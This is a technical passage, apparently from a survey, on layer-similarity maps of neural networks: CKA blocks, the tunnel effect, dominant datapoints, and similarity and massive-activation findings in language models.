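The 2020 work also compared the predictions of wide and deep networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-62 and a double-width ResNet-14 both averaged 94.1%, but the images they got wrong differed much more than chance would produce. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues deepened or widened one part of a ResNet-50, and accuracy was about 78.0% either way. The two versions differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would give about 50. The wide version did slightly better on structures and geological formations (74.9% versus 74.6%) and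 the deep one on consumer goods (72.4% versus 72.1%). Because these experiments compared width with depth, they do not show whether having a block affects predictions.

### Probes and deletions inside a block

To find out what the layers in a block contribute, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the image's class. Probe accuracy rises steadily from input to output in networks without a block, but improves little within the block in networks that have one.

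Nguyen and colleagues also removed residual units one at a time, starting from the end of each resolution group. They kept the residual connections, so a removed unit's input passed on unchanged. Removing units from the middle group had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but a larger effect in networks without one. The size of the drop in accuracy varied between training runs and seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was. The researchers suggest that blocks could help engineers find layers to remove when compressing a network.

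ReLU sets about the same proportion of values to zero inside a block as outside it, so each layer in the block still applies a nonlinear transformation to its input, even though CKA between them stays high.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, describe a similar pattern but define it by probe accuracy. They split the network at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, calling the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. They also try a threshold of 98%.

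| Network | Training data | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The boundary is sharp in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 it moves by nine layers when the threshold changes by three percentage points.

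In an MLP with 12 hidden layers, CKA between layers inside the tunnel was high. In VGG-19, representations of images in the same class moved closer together through the tunnel, while the classes moved apart. The number of principal components whose variance was more than a thousandth of the largest component's fell to about the number of classes.

Several results fit the idea that these layers are spare capacity. In MLPs of different depths, the tunnel always started at the fourth layer, so adding layers only made the tunnel longer. Shorter VGG networks trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full network if they had at least as many layers as its extractor. The effect of width was less consistent. In ResNet-34, the tunnel started at layer 24 at a quarter of the base width, layer 20 at the base width, and layer 24 at double width.

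The results on dataset size fit the relative-size explanation less well. CINIC-10 has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but several times as many images, so if that explanation is right, the tunnel should be shorter on CINIC-10. In VGG-19 the tunnel was the same length on both datasets, and in ResNet-34 it was longer on CINIC-10. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that the tunnel depends on the number of classes but not on the number of images. This need not contradict the experiments on blocks, because tunnels and blocks are defined differently. A smaller training set could make late layers more alike without changing where probe accuracy levels off.

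The tunnel also contributes more than its flat probe accuracy suggests. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of VGG-19 to their weights from before training, accuracy fell sharply. VGG-19 has no residual connections, so its late layers have to learn to pass on the extractor's output, and resetting them erases what they learned. Deleting a residual unit still leaves a path for the information, which may be why it lowers accuracy so little.

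In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the effect is. Masarczyk and colleagues had found that probes for unfamiliar classes get worse inside the tunnel, because compression discards information that other tasks need. Harun and colleagues used this loss to measure the tunnel's strength. They divided probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer by probe accuracy at the best layer, on datasets the network had not trained on.

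They classed 39 of their 64 networks as having a strong tunnel because these kept less than 80% of the best accuracy. Four had practically no tunnel. They also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and both were weak.

More varied training data weakened the tunnel. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 weakened it greatly, even with the total fixed at 10,000 images. Increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700, with 100 classes, had much less effect. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%, and higher image resolution also helped.

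Harun and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters per training image plays only a minor role. In one of their comparisons, a VGG network with 75 parameters per image retained 87% of the best accuracy, while a ResNet-34 with 168 retained 63%. This gap may have other causes, because the two networks also differ in depth and design, and depth alone had a similar effect in another comparison.

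Harun and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result about exchanging tunnels. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Combining the extractor from after the first round of training with the tunnel from after the second left accuracy on the first five classes at about 92%. When Harun and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first set fell from 64% to 38% for small images and from 74% to 54% for larger ones. The late layers had learned something specific to each set of classes. Harun and colleagues warn against generalizing from small, low-resolution datasets. Their warning also applies to blocks, since much of the evidence for blocks comes from CIFAR.

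More recently, *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) used the tunnel to make networks smaller. Its method tracks the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at each layer. A layer counts as part of the extractor if its ratio has risen since the first pass through the data, and as part of the tunnel if it has fallen. Once these labels have stayed the same for 15 passes, the method replaces the late layers with a small classifier and training continues. The reduced MLPs, VGGs and ResNets had far fewer parameters and were about as accurate as the originals. This shows that a smaller network is enough for the task, but because the networks trained further after the cut, it does not show that the late layers of the finished original did nothing. Sciandra and colleagues also relate the tunnel to the fall in estimated ID in late layers, but their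 method does not measure ID.

### What overparameterization could mean for a language model

The experiments linking blocks to relative size all used image networks and date from before 2025. Some related findings now exist for language models. For example, *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that layers at similar depths have similar activations in different models, a counterpart to the matching layers outside blocks. It is less clear whether a language model can be large relative to its data in the way that a CIFAR classifier is.

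By a simple count, current language models are small relative to their training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The two image classifiers that Harun and colleagues compared had 75 and 168 parameters per image. An image and a token are not equivalent, but each gives the network one answer to predict.

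Morris and colleagues offer a more precise comparison, in bits. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which a model can only memorize, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If each of its 15 trillion training tokens contained just one bit of information that the model could not predict from general patterns, the total would be about 500 times what the model could store. Their tabulated capacity estimates come from models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying them to a model this large is an extrapolation, but a factor of 500 leaves a wide margin for error.

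Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize until they reach their capacity, then increasingly learn general patterns. This suggests defining a model as overparameterized if its capacity exceeds the information in its training data. By this definition, a language model trained on trillions of tokens is not overparameterized. The same model could be overparameterized relative to a small fine-tuning dataset. However, it starts fine-tuning with trained weights, whereas the networks in the block experiments started with random ones.

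A model can also have more layers than it needs for a given input, even if it makes full use of its parameters as a whole. The tunnel experiments come closer to testing this, because they measure how many layers a task requires. For a language model, that number could vary from one token to the next, since completing a common phrase may take fewer layers than solving an arithmetic problem.

Layers can also be similar because they have learned too little. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, compare two models with nearly the same architecture. Llama-3.1-8B predicts one token at a time, and LLaDA-8B fills in hidden tokens over several passes. They measure similarity as the average cosine between a token's vectors at two layers, so their maps are not directly comparable to CKA maps. In Llama, the later layers are more similar to one another,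 which they attribute to undertraining. In LLaDA, early layers are almost identical across ranges of more than 15 layers, which they attribute to overtraining. They base this diagnosis on weight statistics, which are indirect evidence of how well a layer has been trained.

Conzelmann and colleagues also trained two models of 160 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing only the training objective. They report that the objective caused the difference in how similar the layers are. The difference cannot be due to the network's size relative to its data, which was the same for both models.

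The design of the layers also affects how much damage deleting one does. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two 80-layer language models that were trained on the same 250 billion tokens but apply normalization in different places. Deleting one of the first few layers ruined the predictions. Beyond these, deleting an earlier layer did less damage than deleting a later one in both models, but the difference in normalization made deleting early layers more damaging in one model than in the other.

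Many other studies of language models find that the middle-to-late layers are the most redundant, according to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026). The paper also cites evidence from Llama and Qwen models that the objective used to identify redundant layers can substantially change which layers appear redundant.

The language-model comparisons here vary the training objective, the placement of normalization or the test for redundancy. They show that a network's size relative to its data is not the only influence on how similar or redundant its layers are, but they don't show whether relative size produces blocks in language models as it does in image classifiers. An experiment equivalent to the one with shrinking training sets would train the same language model on progressively less text and check whether blocks appear.

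## The dominant directions and examples that produce the blocks

Nguyen and colleagues first described blocks in 2020 and traced them to one principal component shared by all the layers in a block. In 2022 they found that, in the networks they examined, this component comes from a small group of test images, often with the same background colour, that produce very large activations in many consecutive layers.

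### One shared component

CKA weights components by their variance, so when the first components of two layers explain nearly all the variance in those layers, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the images' positions along them. To see whether this happens inside blocks, Nguyen and colleagues examined a deep network and a wide one, both trained on CIFAR-10. They plotted the first component's share of the variance at every layer. They also mapped the squared correlation between the first components of every pair of layers and compared this map with the CKA map.

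The first component explained most of the variance in the layers that formed the block, and the map of squared correlations had a similar block. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block nearly disappeared.

In networks without a block, the first components explained only a small share of the variance, and the map of squared correlations looked little like the CKA map. Removing the first component left the CKA map mostly unchanged, so the removal does not lower similarity in every network.

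Nguyen and colleagues also compared training runs of the same architecture, because a block sometimes appears in one run and not in another. They pooled the activations from the last two resolution groups, where blocks usually form, and found that the first principal component explained a clearly larger share of the variance in the runs with a block. Network size cannot explain this difference, because the runs differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images.

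A block requires each of its layers to have a dominant component and to pass on the same pattern of images along it. If each layer spread the images along its dominant component in a different pattern, CKA between the layers would be low. Residual addition makes it easy to pass on the pattern, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since blocks also appear in networks without it.

### A few images with very large activations

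In their later work, Nguyen and colleagues looked at where individual test images fall along the first component. In a ResNet-164 with a block, the distribution had two separate peaks. Most images had small values, but a small group, which they call dominant datapoints, had much larger ones, some orders of magnitude above the median.

The same images were dominant throughout the block. For example, the images with the largest values at layer 250 also had the largest values at layer 500 (counting every intermediate result as a layer). This is why the first components of different layers in the block match. In networks without a block, the distribution of values had a single peak, and the images with the largest values differed from layer to layer.

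A small fraction of the images can create a dominant component. Suppose 1% of the images lie 10 units away from the rest in one direction, and each group has a total variance of 1 around its own mean. The separation between the groups adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99, about half of the new total, which can be enough to bring CKA close to 1. If 5% of the images lie that far away, the separation accounts for about 83% of the variance.

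Dominant datapoints lie far out because their activation vectors are long. In the layers of the block, these vectors are much longer than the median for a random batch of images, and they point in similar directions. Across images, vector length correlates strongly with position along the first component.

This suggests that a block's sharp edge on the CKA map can mark the layer where the activations of a few images become large, even if nothing changes abruptly for the other images. CKA is low between a layer where those few images are extreme outliers and one where they are not, as Davari and colleagues' theorem on moving part of a point cloud predicts.

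### Blue in one run, white in another

The dominant datapoints of a network look alike. In one training run of ResNet-164, they all had blue backgrounds of slightly different shades. In another run of the same architecture on the same data, they had white backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues found other simple features in networks trained on the Patch Camelyon tissue images, where the dominant datapoints had clear pink backgrounds in one network and large dark spots in others.

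These differences explain why layers inside blocks are so dissimilar across training runs. Suppose 5% of the test images have blue backgrounds and dominate one run, while a different 5% have white backgrounds and dominate another. The correlation between the images' positions along the two first components is then −0.05/0.95, or about −0.05, and its square is about 0.003. If these components explain nearly all the variance, CKA between the runs is close to zero. This low score shows that the runs have different dominant datapoints, but almost nothing about whether they represent the other 90% of the images differently.

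Photographs with blue backgrounds may also share other features, such as a plane or a bird in the middle. To separate the colour from the content, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the top left pixel of a photograph. These solid-colour images had even larger activations in the block than the original photographs.

| Test image | Network with blue dominant datapoints | Network with white dominant datapoints |
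|---|---|---|
| Solid blue | Very large activations | Much smaller activations |
| Solid white | Much smaller activations | Very large activations |
| Solid green | No strong activations | No strong activations |

Each of the two networks has very large activations only for a uniform square of its own colour, so these activations can't be explained just by the square being unlike a normal photograph. A solid pink image had the same effect in the Patch Camelyon network with pink dominant datapoints. Colour is therefore enough to produce the large activations, without any object in the picture.

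### Leaving the dominant images out

If dominant datapoints cause the block, it should disappear from a map computed without them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in three training runs of ResNet-164. They ranked the test images by their positions along the first component of layer 300, dropped the highest-ranking ones and computed CKA on the rest. They did not retrain the networks, so only the point cloud changed.

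Dropping the top 10% of the images completely removed the block in all three runs. In one of them, dropping the top 1% was enough. The first component's share of the variance also fell substantially.

Dropping the most extreme images lowers the variance along a component in any point cloud, so the block should weaken somewhat even without dominant datapoints. But if the positions along the first component followed a bell curve, dropping the 10% furthest from the centre would leave about 62% of the variance along it. A component that explained 80% of the total variance would still explain about 71%, and the block would remain. The block's complete disappearance fits a small, distant group of images much better than a broad spread.

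The number of dominant datapoints varies between networks. In random batches of 128 test images, Nguyen and colleagues counted 14 (about 11%) for a wide ResNet-38 and 2 (about 2%) for a ResNet-164. Removing a fixed 1% of the images would therefore work for some networks but miss most of the dominant datapoints in others. For the wide network, dropping 20% of the images gave a map only modestly different from the one at 10%.

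Replacing the test images can also change the maps, as removing some of them does. Nguyen and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and computed their maps on other image collections. The blocks remained with distorted CIFAR-10 images and with photographs from CIFAR-100, which come from the same source but show different classes. Tissue images from Patch Camelyon gave very different maps. Whether a block appears therefore depends on the images as well as on the network.

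### Other kernels

The linear kernel gives the dominant datapoints particularly strong influence because two long vectors that point the same way have a very large dot product. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a cosine kernel and an RBF kernel. The cosine kernel divides each dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. The RBF kernel depends on distance, and they tried six bandwidths between 0.2 and 10 times the median distance between images.

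The cosine and RBF kernels were both still sensitive to the dominant datapoints. With the cosine kernel, similarity is high among the dominant datapoints and among the other images, but low between the two groups. With the RBF kernel, a dominant datapoint is dissimilar to all the non-dominant images and to most other dominant datapoints. The dominant datapoints' vectors point in similar directions but differ in length, so the distances between them are large.

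The maps of a small ResNet-38 without a block looked much the same with every kernel. Those of a wide ResNet-38 and a ResNet-164 differed considerably, and the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks. Once Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant datapoints, no map had a large block, and the large networks' maps varied with the kernel no more than the small network's. Kornblith and colleagues had found earlier that linear and RBF kernels usually agree, but this may not hold for a network with dominant datapoints, so a large disagreement between kernels is a reason to check for such datapoints.

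### How the dominant images change during training

A block's outline can stay stable while the dominant datapoints that produce it change. Nguyen and colleagues followed a ResNet-110 through 300 passes over CIFAR-10. Part of the block was visible on the similarity map after the first pass, and the map changed little after the 20th. But during the first half of training, the layers inside the block were very different from those in the finished network, and the dominant datapoints settled much later than the outline. In a second run, the block took slightly longer to form, and the dominant datapoints again kept changing long after its outline was fixed.

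The first component becomes dominant very early in training. In a ResNet-110, it began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps. At 128 images per step, the network had by then processed fewer than 4,000 of the 50,000 training images.

Individual images can also lose and regain their dominance. Nguyen and colleagues chose an image that was dominant in a finished ResNet-164 and traced it back through training. Its value along the first component was very low before training and dropped sharply at passes 120 and 240. At these points, its activations were no longer unusually large, and the network's hidden states were highly dissimilar to those of the finished network. The differences between runs begin near the start of training, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to both the starting weights and the batches of images each network receives.

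Work on a different question may explain why training amplifies a feature as simple as background colour. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its error on each training image. The images whose error changed most from one step to the next included small groups that shared a strong feature, such as a blue sky.

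Most CIFAR-10 images with a bright blue sky show planes, but some show birds or other things. At the start of training, a network has no features that distinguish birds from planes, but its activations already differ between images with and without sky. The quickest way to reduce the error on these images is therefore to use the sky to estimate how likely each class is. Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that training amplifies the sky feature for this reason. Images of planes and birds against the sky then pull the weights in opposite directions, because a stronger link between sky and planes improves the predictions for planes and worsens them for birds.

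They tested this account with a solid sky-coloured image, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done. The network's feature vector for this image lengthened rapidly early in training. The predicted probability of "plane" then swung up and down from step to step, while the vector slowly shortened.

This could explain why dominant datapoints appear so early and have simple features. The connection is a hypothesis, though, because Rosenfeld and Risteski did not compute similarity maps or study blocks. It doesn't explain why the networks of Nguyen and colleagues still have dominant datapoints at the end of training, since the sky feature in Rosenfeld and Risteski's network weakened as training continued. It also doesn't explain why blocks appear only in networks that are large relative to their data, since the training data contains blue skies whatever the size of the network.

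### Training networks without blocks

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to prevent blocks from forming by making colour unreliable during training. They randomly dropped colour channels and varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images, and the blocks became much weaker. This supports the idea that background colour causes the blocks, but the change also made the training data more varied. The same networks develop blocks when they have less data, so the extra variety alone might have weakened the blocks.

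A more direct method penalizes the dominant component itself. At each training step, the method estimates what share of a layer's variance the first component explains and adds a penalty to the training objective when the share exceeds 20%:

penalty = α · max(λ₁/Σλⱼ − 0.2, 0)

Here λ₁ is the variance along the first component, Σλⱼ is the total variance, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues chose the 20% threshold by looking at networks without blocks.

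Computing all the principal components at every step would be slow, so Nguyen and colleagues estimated only the first one, using power iteration. If the rows of X are the centered vectors of the current batch, this method multiplies a trial direction u by XᵀX and rescales the result to length 1. The multiplication stretches u most along the component with the greatest variance, so repeating it turns u towards that component. They performed one multiplication per training step, starting from the previous step's result. They applied the penalty only after ReLU operations, from the second resolution group onwards.

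The penalty eliminated the blocks, and average accuracy was slightly higher with it in all 14 comparisons. The table shows seven of them.

| Training data | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | ResNet-26, 8 times the width | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | ResNet-38, 10 times the width | 80.3% | 81.4% |
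| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10 times the width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, 10 times the width | 80.5% | 81.1% |

The gains were between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and the small CIFAR-10 subset, but at most 0.2 on the full CIFAR-10. They suggest that a network can be at least as accurate without a block, but they do not show that blocks harm a network. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any change to training can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the block. They also tuned α, which gave the penalized networks an extra setting to optimize.

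Other common training methods had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularization, which combines the outputs of parallel branches in random proportions during training, eliminated the block at every network size tested. Transfer learning, which starts from weights already learned on other data, weakened the blocks, but the largest network still had one. Reducing the batch size from 128 images to 16 also weakened them, especially in deep networks.

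Hidden states also became more similar across training runs when the networks used the penalty, Shake-Shake or transfer learning. Part of this increase would be expected from CKA alone, because similarities among the other images can affect the score once run-specific outliers no longer dominate it. The increase therefore does not prove that the methods made the networks process ordinary images more alike.

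Davari and colleagues instead changed the maps after training, by retraining wide ResNets to produce the similarity map of a narrow one. This had little effect on accuracy, and they report similar results for vision transformers. The results show that a network's accuracy does not depend on the block pattern, but because the retraining optimizes the map directly, they do not explain why the pattern forms in ordinary training.

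### Blocks as evidence of a processing stage

The blocks reflect a real property of the images, which a solid square of the right colour is enough to reproduce. Background colour can help with the task, since a blue background makes a plane more likely, but it is visible in the input, so a network does not need many layers to detect it. The task also does not seem to require any particular block. One run has a block based on blue backgrounds and another has one based on white backgrounds, while networks trained with the penalty have no block and are just as accurate. The fact that some layers of an image classifier form a block is therefore poor evidence that they perform a distinct function.

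A block is equally poor evidence that its layers do nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found from the ReLU activations that each layer in a block still transforms its input nonlinearly. Excluding the dominant datapoints also removes the large block of near-identical layers, so the layers do rearrange the other images to some extent.

A nonlinear change is not necessarily useful. The accuracy of linear probes improves little from layer to layer inside a block, and deleting some of the block's residual units barely affects the network's accuracy. Both results were measured on all the test images, most of which are not dominant datapoints, so they are evidence of redundancy that does not depend on CKA. They do not show whether the redundancy and the dominant datapoints have the same cause. Repeating the probes and deletions in networks trained with the penalty would help answer this. If the layers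 were still redundant without the block, the block would be at most a side effect of excess capacity.

All of these experiments used image networks, mostly large ones trained on small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues say that language models need separate study because they are trained on much larger and more varied datasets. Language models also have a few extremely large activations, but the cause could be different from that in image classifiers, where background colours produce them.

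## Similarity maps of language models

The blocks in similarity maps of image classifiers come largely from dominant datapoints, a few images with very large activations. Language models also have a few very large activations, but these occur on particular tokens, so their effect on a map depends on which tokens the point cloud contains. Residual addition also affects the maps, and its effect is easy to estimate.

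### The similarity that residual addition produces

Suppose a token's vector starts with length 1, and each layer adds an update of length 0.3 at right angles to everything added before. After n layers, the cosine between the starting vector and the current one is

1/√(1 + 0.09n).

The cosine similarity to the starting vector is 0.96 after one layer, 0.73 after ten and 0.51 after 32. On a map of cosines between layers, the values fall smoothly on both sides of the diagonal. The band of high similarity widens towards the output because the vector grows with depth, and an update of fixed size changes the direction of a longer vector less. Layers 20 and 30, for example, have a cosine of 0.87, compared with 0.73 across the first ten layers.

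CKA falls more slowly because it compares dot products between inputs. If the updates are 0.3 times as long as the original vectors, their dot products are only 0.09 times as large. If each update also arranges the inputs in a new, unrelated pattern and spreads its variance as evenly as the original vectors do, CKA with the starting layer is 1/√(1 + 0.0081n) after n layers, or 0.96 after ten layers and 0.89 after 32. A CKA map could therefore show high similarity throughout even though every layer adds something new. Residual addition of this kind doesn't produce the edge of a block, however, where similarity drops within a layer or two.

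### Two blocks in fine-tuned encoders

Some of the clearest blocks in language models appear in encoders, which process a whole text in both directions. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned three encoders, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, on twelve language tasks. Each point cloud contains one vector per text, taken from a special first token that the model uses to predict the answer.

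Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's CKA map was a smooth gradient, much as residual addition would produce. After the model was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the map had two blocks, covering roughly the first 10 and the last 14 of its 24 layers. Almost every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model had this two-block pattern. The early layers still resembled those of the original model, but the late layers were largely unlike any layer of the original.

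ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, so the edge between the blocks in its similarity map cannot come from a difference in weights. The same operation must have a different effect on the vectors it receives later in the network.

Phang and colleagues found that the late layers were also similar between two ALBERT models fine-tuned with different random restarts. They attribute this similarity to the pretrained weights that both models started from. The blocks of image classifiers, in contrast, differ between runs.

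Many of the late layers contributed little to the task. With its last four layers removed and no further training, a RoBERTa model for classifying reviews reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the full model. ELECTRA had no clear blocks on most tasks, and removing even one or two late layers sharply reduced its accuracy. Phang and colleagues suggest that its different pretraining task may be the reason.

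Each model processed at most 40,000 examples during fine-tuning, which is few for a large pretrained network. This fits the idea that blocks appear when a network is large relative to its data, but ELECTRA had the same fine-tuning and mostly lacked blocks. The blocks might also come from a dominant direction that the layers share. On a task with two possible answers, the late layers might separate the texts mainly by the predicted answer, which would make their first principal components match. Breaking the CKA scores down by component would test this.

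Models that predict the next token can also have groups of similar layers. *CRaSh* (2023) describes such groups in OPT-1.3B and finds that removing layers from within a group changes the model's predictions less than removing layers at regular intervals. It illustrates this with the predictions for a few tokens, so the evidence is limited.

### Change points in chat models

An edge on a map can be located without plotting every pair of layers. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compare each layer ℓ with its k neighbours on either side:

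δ(ℓ) = (1/2k) Σ CKA(layer ℓ, layer ℓ + j), for j from −k to k, leaving out 0.

A low value means that the representation changes quickly around that layer. The layers with the lowest values are called change points. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the last-token vectors shifted markedly between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset and changed little after layer 15. This shift may mark the edge of a block, but high similarity between neighbouring layers is not enough to establish a block.

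The change points coincided with the layers that fine-tuning altered most. To identify those layers, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned a model, replaced a few neighbouring layers at a time with their earlier versions, and measured how much the error increased. In five chat and instruction-tuned models, the rank correlation between δ and the error after replacement ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, depending on the model and dataset. In LLaMA-2-7B before any chat training, it ranged from −0.31 to 0.15.

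The relation between change points and fine-tuning may therefore depend on a model's earlier training. The correlations are also less precise than they would be if each layer gave independent values. The values of δ for neighbouring layers are averages over mostly the same layers, and the replaced groups overlap too.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues then asked which principal components changed at these points. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the first component was almost the same in neighbouring layers throughout the network. The similarity of the first three components together dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12, in line with δ. When they compared the first ten components, the drops disappeared. They concluded that the second and third components cause most of the shift.

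This differs from the blocks in image classifiers, where the first component accounts for most of the variance. In these language models, the largest components have similar variances, so CKA can fall even if the first component stays the same. If three equally large components accounted for all the variance and only one matched between two layers, CKA would be 1/3.

### What the leading components carry

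The leading components can affect what a model writes. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues removed them at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while the model answered multiple-choice commonsense questions. They had centered the vectors, so removing a component set every input's value along that component to the average.

Without the first component, the model dropped its usual response format and answered directly. The meaning of the response stayed the same in 87% of cases. Most of the changes were to standard openings unrelated to the question, such as "Sure!".

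Removing the first three components had a larger effect. In the example from Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, the model began to explain and assess each option. Removing ten components changed little more than the wording. The same removals at layers such as 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers. The researchers infer from this that the second and third components help the model summarize its reasons into a conclusion.

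The evidence for the first component is stronger, because they classified many responses to measure its effect. Their claim about summarizing relies mainly on example responses, and a switch from a short answer to an explanation could also be a change of format. But general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the results differ between layers and between components. These directions affect the output, so a similarity score that depends on them can reflect something the model uses. In image classifiers, by contrast, the dominant direction often reflected only a background colour.

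### Three kinds of map from 2026

More recent work covers more parts of the network, but no single pattern has emerged. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records activations at 11 sites in every layer, including the inputs to the attention and MLP parts, several intermediate results and both outputs. A 32-layer model has 352 sites, which give 61,776 pairs of sites. The point cloud for each site contains every token of every input text.

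Lee and colleagues use the CKA scores to place the sites along a single axis. They keep the highest 10% of the scores in each row of the map, then compare the rows. These comparisons define a random walk that moves more often between similar sites, and sites that the walk connects easily get nearby positions. They computed these positions for six base models and for versions trained to reason. The overall profiles were similar, but some positions shifted noticeably. In each model, they selected a span with large shifts, covering 15% to 35% of the layers.

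To test whether the shifts mattered, the researchers copied the weights of each span from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of maths problems. Spans chosen directly from changes in the CKA scores gave lower accuracy in all 18 comparisons. The choice of span also depended on the inputs. Problems from a harder competition, AIME 2025, gave spans that did not overlap the original ones in any of the six models. The analysis locates differences between two models, so it does not show whether either model has blocks.

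A practical problem led Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, to look for edges within one model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them, which can speed up writing. Some draft models use hidden states from several layers of the large model, and these should not all contain the same information. Goel and colleagues measure the change between neighbouring rows of the CKA map:

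transition score = √ Σ (CKA of layer ℓ + 1 with layer j − CKA of layer ℓ with layer j)²,

where the sum runs over all layers j. A high score means that two neighbouring layers have different similarities to the rest of the network. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the scores separated two large groups of similar layers in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, similarity was high throughout, except at the first and last layers.

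However, their cloud for each layer has only 32 vectors. They selected the tokens after which the model was least certain what would come next, divided them into groups of 32, and averaged the groups position by position. With so few points, the expected score for unrelated data would be about 0.99 if all 4,096 coordinates of the Llama model varied independently, and 0.38 if the participation ratio were only 20. The edges may still be real, but the high scores between them are hard to interpret.

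The results from the draft models are also inconclusive. The draft models that performed best on average used three layers chosen by spectral entropy alone. They had 1.6% to 2.2% more proposed tokens accepted than draft models with layers at standard positions. Adding the CKA transitions to the selection method did not improve on this.

In the third kind of map, similarity declines gradually as layers get farther apart. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found this pattern in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes. They measured the cosine between each token's vectors at different layers, using ten maths problems and 64 passes per problem. The average cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.930. If all the updates were at right angles to the current vector, this cosine would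 correspond to updates about 0.4 times as long as that vector.

The smooth pattern does not mean that the layers are redundant. The intact model solved 70% of the problems, compared with an average of 60.9% without one layer and 28.8% without four consecutive layers. Removing the first four layers reduced accuracy to zero.

By contrast, Conzelmann and colleagues, who also used cosines, found that long runs of early layers in LLaDA-8B were almost identical. The two analyses may have used different versions of the model or different inputs. Cosines between uncentered vectors can also be high because of a few large coordinates that change little from layer to layer. Repeating both analyses without those coordinates would help test whether they explain the discrepancy.

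| Study | Model | Points or tokens compared | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | ALBERT before fine-tuning | First-token vectors | Smooth gradient |
| Phang and colleagues | Fine-tuned ALBERT and RoBERTa | First-token vectors | Two blocks |
| Liu, Hsiung and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Last-token vectors | Shift at layers 8 to 14, then little change |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32 averages of selected tokens | Two large groups in the middle |
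| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 averages of selected tokens | Similar except at both ends |
| Zhong and colleagues | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Tokens from ten maths problems | Smooth diagonal band |

### Massive activations

A few coordinates in a language model can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the about 40,000 values for a short sentence were massive.

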